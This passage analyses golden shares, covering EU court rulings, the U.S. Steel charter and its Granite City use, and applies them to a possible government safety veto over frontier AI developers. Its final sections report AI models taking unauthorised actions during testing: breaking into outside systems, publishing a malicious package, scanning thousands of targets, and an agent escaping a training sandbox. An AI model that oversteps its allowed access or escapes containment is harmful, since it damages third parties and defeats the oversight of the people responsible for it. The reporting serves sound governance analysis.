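The judges in the Belgian case also considered whether ordinary regulation would have been enough. The Commission suggested that Belgium could encourage long-term supply contracts, use licences or write precise standards for gas companies. The judges doubted that contracts or licences alone would let the government react quickly in a crisis, and thought precise standards might restrict companies even more than a right to object in specific situations. A government could make the same argument for a safety veto, since a new model may have dangers that no existing standard covers. The argument is weaker where a regulator can already halt a release within days.

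### Prior consent and later objection

If a decision needs prior consent, an official can block it by ignoring the request. The judges preferred a power to object afterwards because it requires the government to act, and they listed the need for prior approval among the faults of the Spanish law.

The choice between prior consent and later objection did not decide the cases, however. France's veto over Elf's subsidiaries was a right of later objection, and it failed, like the rest of the decree, because nothing limited the minister's discretion. The European Court of Justice accepts prior consent if the criteria are objective, non-discriminatory and known in advance, and if everyone affected has a legal remedy. A government with clear grounds can therefore use either form, though it will have to explain why it needs prior consent, the stricter one.

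Whether the company may act while the government is still deciding matters especially for AI models. Belgium told the judges that its notice procedure for pipelines kept officials informed but did not suspend the transaction. That risk is tolerable with a pipeline, which stays in the ground after a sale, but an objection to the release of a downloadable model would come too late if people had already downloaded it.

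Belgium's procedure for board decisions is a better starting point, since a request from the government's representatives suspended the decision for a short, fixed period. A similar safety veto could require the developer to notify the veto holder and wait, then allow the release if the deadline passed without an objection. The developer could lose less time by giving notice while its own final tests were still running. EU judges might ask why a company should have to wait when the government has raised no concern. The best answer is that some releases are irreversible, but that does not apply to a model that the developer keeps on its own servers and can switch off. A careful drafter might therefore require a wait only for irreversible releases.

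### Company articles and special laws

According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law site, a golden share can come from legislation or from a change to a company's charter agreed between the government and the company. Britain tried to use this distinction to defend its share in BAA. The share gave the transport secretary a veto over winding up the company, selling an airport or giving up majority control of a subsidiary that owned one. A separate article of the company's charter imposed the usual 15 percent cap.

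Britain argued that all of this was ordinary company law. Companies often issue shares with different rights, including shares with no vote, and Britain said a government should be able to hold a special class as a private investor can. Its lawyers warned that if the treaty applied to this share, ordinary shareholders in any company could use the treaty to challenge a class with extra votes.

The European Court of Justice disagreed because BAA's articles were not adopted in the normal way. The minister had approved them, as the Airports Act 1986 required, so the state had acted as a public authority even though its rights were set out in a company document. The judgment dates from May 13, 2003, although ECGI's briefing places it in 2002.

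Britain also declined to argue that the share served any public interest. It therefore had no other defence once it lost on whether the rules restricted capital at all, and the judges never considered whether a government might have good reason to control the sale of an airport. The ruling is strong authority on private law, but it gives almost no guidance on what kind of veto over an airport would be justified.

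Giving up a golden share does not automatically remove every restriction that came with it. When Britain told the Commission that it would give up its share, it did not say whether it would also change the article containing the 15 percent cap, according to a Commission statement in *Vrij verkeer van kapitaal*, a Dutch parliamentary news page.

The BAA reasoning might allow a golden share without a statutory basis. If a developer freely sold a government the share on terms it might have offered any investor, the government could argue that it was acting as a private party. That argument would be much harder to make if the government had obtained the share in return for approving a merger or a model release, since no private investor can grant such approval.

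Germany passed a special law for Volkswagen in 1960, when the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each owned 20 percent of the carmaker. The law prevented any shareholder from casting more than 20 percent of the votes, and it raised the majority for important resolutions from 75 percent to 80 percent. An investor who bought 45 percent of Volkswagen would therefore have had no more votes than Lower Saxony, which could have blocked any important resolution the investor proposed. As long as it owned any shares, each government could also appoint two members of the supervisory board, which oversees the company's managers.

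Germany said that the Volkswagen Law protected workers, small shareholders and jobs. In 2007 the European Court of Justice found that Germany had not explained how the special rights in the law would achieve any of those aims, according to the court's press release *The Volkswagen Law restricts the free movement of capital* (2007). A government would have the same problem if it held a veto over where an AI developer puts its headquarters and justified that veto by AI safety.

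Germany then repealed the voting cap and the right to appoint board members, but kept the 20 percent blocking minority. The Commission sued again, asking for a penalty of more than €280,000 for each day that Germany failed to comply, and lost in 2013. *La Cour de justice rejette le recours formé par la Commission* (2013), from the European Court of Justice's press office, explains that the earlier judgment had condemned the blocking minority only in combination with the voting cap, which Germany had repealed.

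The court decided that Germany had complied with the 2007 judgment, but it did not separately test whether the blocking minority was proportionate. The German broadcaster DW therefore overstated the ruling when it reported that the court had found no violation of EU rules in the revised law. The court also refused to consider a similar clause in Volkswagen's articles of association, because the 2007 case had been about the law. An adviser to the court had already criticised the 2007 judgment for leaving "room for argument," according to Courthouse News.

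### Portugal Telecom

Portugal used its golden shares only days before the court ruled against them. The government held 500 of these shares in Portugal Telecom, which let it veto changes to the company's articles and other important decisions, according to Telecompaper's *EU court rules govt's golden shares in PT illegal*. In summer 2010, the Spanish company Telefónica offered €7.15 billion for Portugal Telecom's stake in Vivo, Brazil's largest mobile operator. Shareholders voted overwhelmingly to sell, but the government vetoed the sale, according to City AM's *PT’s golden shares ruled illegal by EU*.

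On July 8 the European Court of Justice (2010) ruled that Portugal's golden shares were an unjustified restriction on capital. The judges objected that the state's influence over management was out of proportion to its holding, according to the trade news report *EU rules against Portugal’s use of golden share in Brazil deal*. Golden shares are designed to give their holder such disproportionate influence. On this reasoning, practically any golden share that a member state holds by virtue of its public powers will need a justification, however narrow its list of reserved decisions.

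The Commission had brought the case in 2008, so the government kept its veto through more than two years of litigation and could still use it at the end. Belgium's case had taken almost four years from the Commission's first letter to the judgment. That is far too slow for a dispute over a model release, so a developer would need something like the Belgian appeal, which let a national court suspend the minister's decision while it considered the case.

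Portugal may still have had bargaining power after losing in court. The government said it would respect the ruling but look for ways to comply that also protected national interests. City AM reported that some analysts took this to mean it would try to win concessions from Telefónica. Lawson had done much the same with BP.

### Eighteen rulings and what governments did next

According to ECGI, the Court of Justice delivered 18 rulings on golden shares between 2000 and 2013, and only two arrangements survived. One is clearly Belgium's. The other may be Volkswagen's blocking minority, although that survived because of how the judges had worded an earlier ruling. *Free movement of capital and golden shares in Volkswagen* (2014) gives a different count, listing 15 cases and only one in which the judges found the special rights justified.

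These figures show how strict the judges were, but not how likely a well-drafted veto is to survive, because the Commission chose which governments to sue and many of the arrangements had similar faults. Agence Europe's *Court rules against golden share held by Italian state* (2009) reports that Italy lost that year because its law did not set out clearly enough when the treasury could use its powers in companies including the energy group Eni and Telecom Italia. France and Spain had lost for much the same reason. Few governments seem to have copied Belgium's combination of a short list, deadlines, written reasons and an appeal, so the judges had little chance to approve it again.

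Werner (2017), in the *Journal of European Public Policy*, found that governments' reactions to defeat depended mainly on whether they had another way to protect the same interest. Political pressure to comply and the costs of legal uncertainty, which earlier research had emphasised, mattered less. According to ECGI's summary of the research, France could give up its share in Elf because it already screened foreign investment in energy. Germany and Italy had no comparable substitute and fought for years to keep their special rights.

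The pattern is plausible, but it comes from case studies of a few countries and fits some examples better than others. ECGI cites Britain's golden shares in the water and regional electricity companies as an example, but these had ended by 1996, before the first of the 18 rulings, so Britain cannot have given them up in response. Portugal and Greece abolished their golden shares under the terms of international rescue loans, which suggests that outside pressure can also be enough to end them.

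If Werner is right, a government would be most reluctant to give up a safety veto where no regulator could replace it, which is also where a judge would be most likely to find the veto necessary.

### Drafting rules for a safety veto

These rulings bind the EU's 27 member states. If France took a golden share in Mistral, the Paris-based AI developer, the share would have to satisfy the test. The treaty also protects capital from outside the EU, so it would cover American investors too. The rulings do not bind the United States, and Britain is no longer an EU member. American and British drafters can still use them as guidance, because the judges examined many state vetoes and explained why most of them gave officials too much freedom.

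EU governments increasingly use investment screening to review foreign purchases of companies. By the end of 2024, 24 member states had screening laws, and EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to make them mandatory in every member state, according to ECGI. EU judges can review the substance of screening decisions, at least where the security concern is not obvious, according to *The Xella Judgment* by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. But screening applies only when someone buys into a company, so it gives a government no say over a model that a developer releases without a change of ownership.

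The judges decided these cases to protect investors, and none of the cases involved a technical judgement about danger. Applying their conditions to AI therefore takes some interpretation, and the rules below are one possible interpretation.

| Condition | Drafting rule for a safety veto |
|---|---|
| Legitimate public interest | Name the serious harms that can justify a refusal, such as help with building biological weapons or attacking power grids. Exclude jobs, prices and political content. |
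| No discrimination | Apply the same grounds whatever the nationality of the developer's investors. |
| Suitability | Reserve only decisions that could cause or spread a named harm. Leave out head offices, hiring and ordinary business deals. |
| Necessity | Use later objection with a short deadline, and let silence count as permission. Make the developer wait only where a release would be irreversible. Do not allow a refusal if a lesser safeguard would remove the danger. |
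| Precise criteria known in advance | Publish the tests and thresholds before the developer has to give notice, and do not change them for a release already under review. |
| Court review | Require written reasons that refer to the published criteria. Let the developer appeal to a court that can see the evidence and quickly suspend a refusal. |

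## The U.S. Steel golden share and its first uses

In June 2025, the U.S. government obtained its first golden share, in U.S. Steel. The share has few of the safeguards that EU judges looked for. The government can use it to block decisions about prices, pay and plant closures, and the clause in the company's charter does not state any grounds for refusing consent. It is still the closest American precedent for a safety veto, and the government threatened to use it within three months.

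### How a banned sale became a golden share

Nippon Steel offered $55 a share for U.S. Steel in December 2023, 40 percent above the market price, and U.S. Steel's shareholders approved the sale the following April. The United Steelworkers union opposed it, and so did Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump during the 2024 presidential campaign. The sale needed clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign purchases of US businesses for security risks. Under Section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, CFIUS can set conditions on a purchase that threatens national security, and the president can block it. According to the Harvard Law Review article *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, the committee found a threat but could not agree on conditions,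 so it left the decision to President Biden.

Biden prohibited the sale on January 3, 2025, and gave the companies 30 days to abandon it. In his order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (2025), he also reserved the authority to issue further orders about the companies. Presidents routinely include such a clause. Trump relied on this one in April to order a new CFIUS review, although he had promised to block the deal himself. No president had previously reopened a review that a predecessor had closed, according to *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025), an analysis for the law firm Weil.

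Trump's order of June 13, the White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, kept the ban in force unless the companies signed a national security agreement and continued to comply with it. A national security agreement is a contract in which the parties to a reviewed deal accept conditions in return for the government's approval. The companies signed that day. They promised about $11 billion of new investment by 2028 and a golden share for the government, according to U.S. Steel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors. Nippon completed the purchase on June 18 for nearly $15 billion.

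The order does not mention a golden share. The companies agreed to the share in the contract and then wrote the vetoes into U.S. Steel's charter. If U.S. Steel closes a plant without consent, the government can argue both that the closure is invalid under the charter and that the companies broke the contract, which would bring back the ban on the sale. The government gained this strong leverage only because a foreign buyer needed its approval. An American AI developer with no foreign buyer would not need that approval.

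Cooley and colleagues point out that Trump kept the clause reserving the president's authority, so a later president could reopen the deal as he did.

### What U.S. Steel needs consent to do

The companies and the government have not published the full national security agreement, according to the Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have*. But the charter is public, and Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, a commentary hostile to the deal, reprints the clause listing the reserved decisions.

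| U.S. Steel needs consent to | Exceptions and limits | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Close, idle or sell the Granite City Works in Illinois | Temporary idling; events beyond the company's control | June 18, 2027 |
| Close, idle or sell any other production site | Temporary idling; events beyond the company's control | June 18, 2035 |
| Reduce employees' base salary | None | June 18, 2030 |
| Reduce, waive or delay the promised investment (about $11 billion by 2028) | The company must receive permits quickly | None |
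| Change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home out of the United States | None | None |
| Buy an American business that competes with it or its suppliers | Only material purchases count | None |
| Let its average spot price fall below 85 percent of a benchmark | Measured over any six months | None |
| Depart from the government's recommendations on trade actions | None | None |
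| Accept direct financial help from the Japanese government | Commercial loans from public lenders; help with research in Japan | None |
| Change how it sources raw materials and steel in the United States | Only material changes count; changes meant to benefit the company or its customers are exempt | None |
| Amend its charter | Changes that the national security agreement provides for | None |

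The government holds one Class G share, which it cannot sell and which brings it no money, according to the law firm Cravath. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the share "perpetual," although three of its restrictions expire. From June 2035, U.S. Steel will be free to close any of its plants but will still need permission to change its name. The drafters put end dates on the restrictions that cost the company most and left some largely symbolic ones open-ended.

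Several items, such as the price floor, are as precise as the thresholds in Rolls-Royce's articles. Steel sold for about $865 a ton in late June 2025, according to S&P Global (2025). If the benchmark averaged that much over six months, U.S. Steel would need consent to let its own average spot price fall below about $735. An accountant could check compliance. But it is hard to see what the floor has to do with national security, since its most obvious effect is to protect other American steelmakers from being undercut. It may also matter little in practice. An analyst told S&P Global that the company's existing contracts already made such low prices unlikely.

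Other items are much looser. The company can change its sourcing without consent if the change is meant to benefit its own operations, and managers could describe almost any change that way. The item on trade is hardly a veto. U.S. Steel needs consent to ignore a government recommendation, so it has to follow every recommendation unless officials excuse it. The drafters turned a power to block into a power to direct by listing refusal as a decision that requires consent. A safety charter could do the same, for instance by requiring consent before a developer departs from "recommended" safeguards.

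The charter may not list every decision that needs the government's consent. In a public summary that Cooley and colleagues quote, U.S. Steel included transfers of production or jobs abroad among these decisions, but the charter clause has no separate item for them. The ban on closing plants would cover many of these transfers, and the unpublished agreement may cover the rest, but an outsider cannot tell the full extent of the government's power.

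David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, told S&P Global that the arrangement was "not that different from what CFIUS often does." The committee has required other companies to keep operations in the United States and to accept a director the government approves. But Plotinsky knew of no earlier case in which CFIUS had required capital spending or a company had issued stock to the government. The most unusual terms are therefore the economic ones, which also have the least to do with security.

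### A clause that names Donald Trump

While Trump is president, U.S. Steel needs the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee." At any other time, the Treasury and Commerce departments hold this power. The White House told the Associated Press that the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is." The charter does not support this, because it gives Trump a personal power that his successors will have only through the two departments.

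Before the deal closed, Trump told reporters on June 12 that the share "gives you total control," according to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025). A veto over eleven kinds of decision is far from total control, but a holder who believes he has total control is likely to ask for things that aren't on the list.

Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer and former national security official, doubts that the clause changes much, because the agencies on CFIUS already report to the president. He is right that a president would normally win a disagreement with them. Still, a department that handles a request is more likely to study it and record its reasons than a president who can settle the matter in a conversation. British ministers also answered to a prime minister, but the articles of privatised companies gave the veto to an office rather than a named politician.

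The companies got one protection against misuse of the veto. The charter bars anyone connected with Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace U.S. Steel's management, from acting as Trump's designee. It also excludes three people by name, according to S&P Global. The drafters evidently saw that someone could use the veto in a private fight over the company, but the clause has no similar protection against a president using it to win an election.

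It is unclear whether the veto belongs to the share. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* argues that the June 2025 charter created a personal power for Trump and not a traditional golden share. Plotinsky likewise thought the share was only a "hook" for the government's right to appoint a director. The distinction makes little practical difference to U.S. Steel, which needs consent either way. But it would matter to a drafter who wanted the veto to end when the government gave up its share, because a veto in a separate clause could remain in force.

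An act that U.S. Steel takes without the required consent is "null and void ab initio," meaning that the law treats it as if it never happened. This works well for transactions, because people are unlikely to buy a steel plant if a court might later rule that the sale had no effect. It works less well for physical acts, because declaring a shutdown void does not restart the plant. Similarly, voiding the release of a downloadable model would not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

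### Granite City

In early September 2025, U.S. Steel told the roughly 800 employees of its Granite City Works that operations would stop in November but that it would keep paying them, according to Paoli (2025), in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*. The company would stop supplying the plant with slabs, the thick blocks of unfinished steel that the plant processes.

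Lutnick heard about the plan and called Dave Burritt, U.S. Steel's chief executive. Lutnick said he would not allow operations to stop and that Trump would use the golden share, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. In a television interview, Lutnick called the idea of paying workers at a plant that wasn't operating "nonsense." U.S. Steel gave way on September 19 and said it would supply slabs to Granite City "indefinitely," according to AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025). The company said its goal had been "to maintain flexibility."

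The government probably had the better argument about whether U.S. Steel needed consent for this plan. The answer depends on the word "idle," which ordinarily covers a plant that has stopped processing steel, even if its workers are still paid. That reading also fits the purpose of the clause, which protects production sites and deals with salaries in a separate item. U.S. Steel's best reply would have been that the charter exempts temporary idling, and that keeping workers on the payroll kept open the option of restarting. But the reports do not mention a restart date, and a shutdown with no planned end is difficult to call temporary. No court considered the question, since U.S. Steel gave up within two weeks.

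It is less clear that the government formally vetoed anything. The Harvard Law Review article and many headlines treated the episode as a veto, but the press accounts describe a phone call and a warning, and mention neither a written request from the company nor a written refusal from Trump. The charter barred U.S. Steel from idling the plant without written consent, so the government could block the plan by doing nothing, which is the weakness of prior consent that EU judges identified.

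A defender of the share can fairly reply that it served its purpose. Nippon and U.S. Steel had argued that the sale would save American plants, while the union had warned that Nippon would close plants and import steel instead. The companies had agreed not to close this plant before June 2027, and Lutnick held them to that quickly and without a lawsuit.

In effect, though, the veto ordered the company to keep producing, and Lutnick reportedly objected to paying people for no work, not to any danger to the country. He did not have to name such a danger because the clause requires no reasons. A safety veto with the same structure would let an official hold up a model release over an unrelated complaint without recording why.

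The Granite City case is more encouraging about whether a government could enforce a veto, because a warning was enough even against a company with a powerful parent. But officials had two months between the announcement and the shutdown, and U.S. Steel had told 800 people its plans. A developer can release a model with much less warning, and its staff may be the only people who know the date.

### Who uses the share now

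On November 20, 2025, Trump put a Commerce Department official in charge of the veto. *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) names William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, as the president's designee. It also appoints David Shapiro, a lawyer at the department, as the government's director on U.S. Steel's board. Both appointments last while the two men work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

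The letter mentions no earlier director. If the seat was empty until November, the government had nobody on the board when U.S. Steel was planning to stop work at Granite City. A director would normally hear of such a plan before the workers do, so an empty seat might explain why Lutnick had to react to a plan the company had already announced.

U.S. Steel promised in its public summary that the government would appoint an "independent" director. Shapiro may be independent of Nippon but not of the government. Kimmitt's position is also delicate, because his part of the department investigates complaints that foreign producers are selling steel in the United States at unfairly low prices. U.S. Steel has an interest in how those cases turn out, so he would have influence over the company even without the share.

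Trump's letter defines the purpose of the share broadly. He wrote that it gives the president "the ability to oversee U.S. Steel's activities" and to ensure that the American plants keep running. The charter, however, grants only consent rights over particular decisions. The letter cannot enlarge those rights, but an official who takes it as a guide to the job might try to use them more widely. The government did publish the letter in the Federal Register, so the public now knows who can give or refuse consent, which no one outside the negotiations could have known in September.

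### The 2026 union contract

The United Steelworkers had opposed the golden share from the beginning. The union mainly objected that Nippon could still move work from union plants in Pennsylvania to non-union plants in Arkansas, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations*. The charter clause protects plants from being closed or idled, but U.S. Steel can still send a plant fewer orders or invest less in it.

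This gap mattered when the union's contract came up for renewal in 2026. Talks began in July, and U.S. Steel offered a five-year contract with an 18 percent wage increase. The old contract expired at the start of September without a deal, and the two sides extended it for 30 days, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg Law report.

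Labor scholars disagreed about whom the share helped. Alvin Velazquez of Indiana University thought it gave the union an advantage, because the president could already block the transfer of jobs abroad, so the union did not have to bargain for that protection. But he called the share a "wild card" under a president who is not a firm supporter of unions. Lee Howard Adler of Cornell University expected the restrictions to slow the union talks. If U.S. Steel cannot easily cut investment when business is bad, it has more reason to be careful about promising higher wages. Observers also thought a settlement at U.S. Steel would press Cleveland-Cliffs, a rival negotiating with the same union, to offer similar guarantees on jobs and investment, even though the government has no veto there.

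The United Steelworkers and U.S. Steel announced a tentative agreement in November. It covers more than 10,000 workers at 13 sites and includes $4.5 billion of investment at plants where the union represents workers, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). The union said this gave its members more security than the national security agreement did alone. Members still had to vote on the contract, and the union had not set a date.

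WPXI mentions no government role in the settlement, so here, unlike at Granite City, private bargaining filled a gap in the government's list. The list protected each plant from closure but did not protect union plants from losing work to other American plants, and the people most affected negotiated their own remedy. The public has no union to negotiate for it if a safety veto leaves out an important decision. A developer that needed consent to sell a model but not to use it internally could exploit that gap until the charter changed.

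The talks also show that a veto can affect negotiations even when nobody uses it. Both sides knew that U.S. Steel could not cut base pay before June 2030 without permission, and that most plants had to stay open until 2035, so the company had fewer threats to make. Whether this was good depends on one's view of the union, but it had little to do with defending the United States.

### The legal case and its critics

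The Harvard Law Review article gives the fullest defence of the share. Its legal argument begins with Section 721, which lets the president decide what counts as a threat to national security and bars courts from reviewing that finding. Judges can still examine the terms of a national security agreement, which must resolve the security concern that justified it. But the government defines that concern, so it can usually show that the terms address it.

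A company can also bring a constitutional challenge. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a company facing action under Section 721 must receive notice, see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to answer it. The article finds no sign that the government failed to do this for U.S. Steel, and adds that the government could correct such a failure by holding further proceedings. It also finds no constitutional right that the terms of the share violate, and concludes that a lawsuit would probably fail.

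In *The Nippon-U.S. Steel Deal, a Golden Share, and Magic Beans*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Heifetz largely agrees about the courts but finds the situation alarming. He argues that judicial review is generally unavailable, so CFIUS can demand almost anything "merely by invoking the words 'national security.'" He sees no security value in protecting salaries or in stopping U.S. Steel from moving its headquarters to another American city. He also doubts that the sale was dangerous, because Japan is a close ally and the American defence industry does not rely on U.S. Steel.

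Heifetz has the stronger case on the economic terms. The article answers critics partly by noting that many of the terms appeared in earlier CFIUS agreements. That is true of keeping production in the United States but, as far as Plotinsky knows, not of the investment requirement. Even if the government has the legal power to impose such terms, it can still use that power poorly. Requiring conditions to serve security does not limit them if nobody outside the government can test whether they do.

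The article's other main points are about consent and flexibility. CFIUS cannot obtain a golden share unless the company agrees to one. That does make a golden share different from a law that applies to everyone, but U.S. Steel and Nippon agreed while a presidential order prohibited their deal. They could accept the terms or lose a sale worth nearly $15 billion. Their consent shows that they preferred the share to the ban, not that they thought its terms were reasonable.

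For AI, the more interesting argument for a golden share is its flexibility. An ordinary national security agreement typically sets fixed rules, and a company that wants an exception has to renegotiate them. Under a golden share, the company can argue for each decision as it comes up. If U.S. Steel needed to close an obsolete mill in 2031, it could offer to expand another one and ask for consent. An AI developer might welcome the same flexibility, since a fixed ban on some capability could be out of date before anyone changed it.

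But the feature that lets an official grant sensible exceptions also lets him demand something in return. The U.S. Steel clause would fail the EU judges' requirement of precise criteria known in advance. The article doesn't discuss requiring published grounds or written reasons under the share, though it calls the decision to acquire new golden shares discretionary until Congress adds "more guardrails."

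The article also acknowledges that golden shares will rarely be the right tool. It argues that they suit deals of moderate risk, because flexibility may be inappropriate where the danger is greatest and the prospect of government involvement may scare off harmless investors. For AI, this would count against relying on a golden share for the most dangerous models. A non-negotiable rule might be safer for those models, with the veto reserved for cases where the evidence is mixed.

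Nobody yet knows how much the share will discourage foreign buyers. Heifetz thinks other buyers may hesitate if they expect similar demands, and Cooley and colleagues note that CFIUS could ask for a golden share in its next case. These are reasonable predictions by lawyers who advise on such deals, but one transaction is not enough to confirm them.

### Austal's offer

Austal, an Australian shipbuilder that makes naval vessels, offered the government rights to information and a veto, whereas U.S. Steel's owners accepted a veto to get past a ban. A company that makes the first offer can propose a short list of rights and justify each one, and the government does not have to threaten it to get an answer. Austal's offer was partly self-interested, since a company that builds warships needs the trust of the government that buys them. Frontier developers that want government contracts may have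 a similar motive.

Offering the government information is as useful as offering it a veto. At Granite City, the government could veto the company's plan but seems to have learned of it only after the company had made it. There was still time to save the plant because a steel plant takes weeks to wind down. An AI developer that volunteered a veto over releases would also need to volunteer its test results early enough for the government to read them before deciding.

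## Defining the safety decisions a veto would cover

The U.S. Steel charter lists eleven kinds of decision, and a lawyer or an accountant could check most of them. A charter for a frontier developer would have to identify when a model can start to do harm, then define how much danger justifies a veto. Seven decisions are plausible candidates.

| Decision | Who takes it | Can outsiders see it? | When harm could begin | What a veto would miss |
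|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a very large training run | Top executives, because of the cost | Partly, from data center construction and power use | Usually later, once the model can act or people can use it | Smaller runs, better algorithms, further training of an existing model |
| Using a new model inside the company | Research managers, often by degrees | Rarely | As soon as the model can act on real systems | Use that the company describes as testing |
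| Public release | Top executives | Yes | Within hours | Private customers and later updates |
| Publishing model weights | Top executives | Yes | Within hours, with no way back | Theft and leaks |
| Moving weights to a less secure site | Engineers and infrastructure managers | No | When a thief copies them, perhaps unnoticed | Poor security at the existing site |
| Weakening the safety policy | Executives, sometimes the board | Yes, if the policy is public | When staff next rely on the weaker rule | A company that ignores its unchanged policy |
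| Changing control | Shareholders and the board | Yes | Months or years later, under the new owner | Deals for staff or technology that involve no shares |

### Training runs and internal use

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well.

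A veto over the start of pretraining would give the government its earliest chance to act, but the veto holder would have to rely on a forecast because there would be no model to test yet. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Such a forecast is weak evidence for a refusal on safety grounds, because general strength does not show whether the model will help someone build a weapon.

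Blocking a training run also leaves the company free to keep looking for better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe this problem for limits on pretraining in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Unused discoveries accumulate while the limit is in place. A rival can steal them, and the company can use them to catch up quickly once the limit is lifted. They still think the delay would be worthwhile, but the same problem means that a veto would delay progress by less than its length suggests.

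Internal use is harder to see than release and may matter more. In December 2026 Kaplan published charts that include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to the Chinese AI news site 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A veto limited to release would not have covered any of the three. Larsen and his co-authors think it plausible that reinforcement learning on today's pretrained models could already produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers and could help build still smarter systems. If they are right, a company could take its most consequential step before releasing the model.

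Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for regulating the firm instead of individual models, so that the rules also cover internal models and research practices. A golden share is held in a firm, so it suits this approach. But the more of the firm's research the share covers, the more it resembles daily supervision.

### Release, publication and storage

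Public release is the most obvious decision to put under the veto, because it is visible and executives usually approve it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also withdraw it later, although it cannot take back what users have already learned. The definition of release should cover access by anyone outside the company except contracted testers. Otherwise a developer could supply the model to ten large business customers and claim that it had not released it.

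Deciding which updates a veto should cover is harder. Ball observes that developers change their models' weights almost weekly, sometimes only to fix a fault, and that researchers are working on models that learn continually. A charter that treats every update as a release would overwhelm the veto holder with notices, but covering only models with a new name would let the developer decide which updates to submit.

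Publishing a model's weights is the strongest candidate for a veto because it is a single, visible and irreversible act. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Ball notes that people who hold the weights can remove the model's safeguards, often with little computing power, and that the developer usually cannot monitor what they do. But Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk. A government should therefore have to show that a particular model is dangerous before blocking its publication, and should not be able to refuse publication as a general policy.

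Moving weights is much less suitable for a veto. A developer with customers around the world may copy its weights to many data centers, and engineers routinely decide where to put them. Agreeing on a security standard in advance, and requiring notice only for sites that fall short of it, would interfere less. Even then, a site that was secure when the weights arrived can become less secure without any further transfer.

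### Safety policies and changes of owner

Many developers publish safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these documents name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. A government might want to stop a company from weakening its framework under competitive pressure.

Whether a change counts as "weakening" a safeguard is a matter of opinion. For example, a company that replaces a crude filter with a better one has removed a safeguard and improved its safety. A company would also be slower to make strict promises if a veto could stop it from withdrawing them. Requiring the company to publish changes several weeks before they take effect would expose most attempts to weaken safeguards without making every old rule permanent.

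A narrow safety veto should probably leave changes of control to other laws, such as those for screening foreign buyers. Golden shares have long covered changes of control, and the British ownership caps show that such provisions are easy to draft, but their connection with safety is loose. Any harm from a careless new owner would come from later decisions about models, which the charter can place under the veto directly. The Britoil takeover also showed how easily a veto over control becomes a negotiation about jobs and offices.

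### Harm during testing

Incidents at Anthropic in 2026 show that testing a model can be dangerous, not just releasing it. On July 30 the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that one model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic had begun reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed similar break-ins by its own models.

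A fourth incident came to light in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates it to January and attributes it to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In all four cases, testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, the models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models. A model can therefore be more dangerous during testing than after release.

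The company had trouble finding out what had happened. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case. It then searched roughly 481 million, using an automated first stage to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other incidents as serious. A developer can take seven months to notice a break-in by its own model, so a government cannot expect to hear about one in time to object.

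The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident on August 4. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing, after testers had deliberately given it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A veto holder that demands more testing before consenting to a release could therefore create some of the danger itself.

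### Acts and omissions

A veto could not have prevented the four incidents caused by the misconfiguration, because nobody decided to connect the models to the internet. The mistake was in a test environment built by an outside contractor. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A company could not submit any of these for consent.

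The same limit applies when a company fails to repair a security hole, skips a test, hires too few people to monitor misuse, or leaves a model running after it behaves badly. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an enclosed computer system meant to contain it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A veto holder could not have ordered that pause, because continuing a run already under way requires no new decision.

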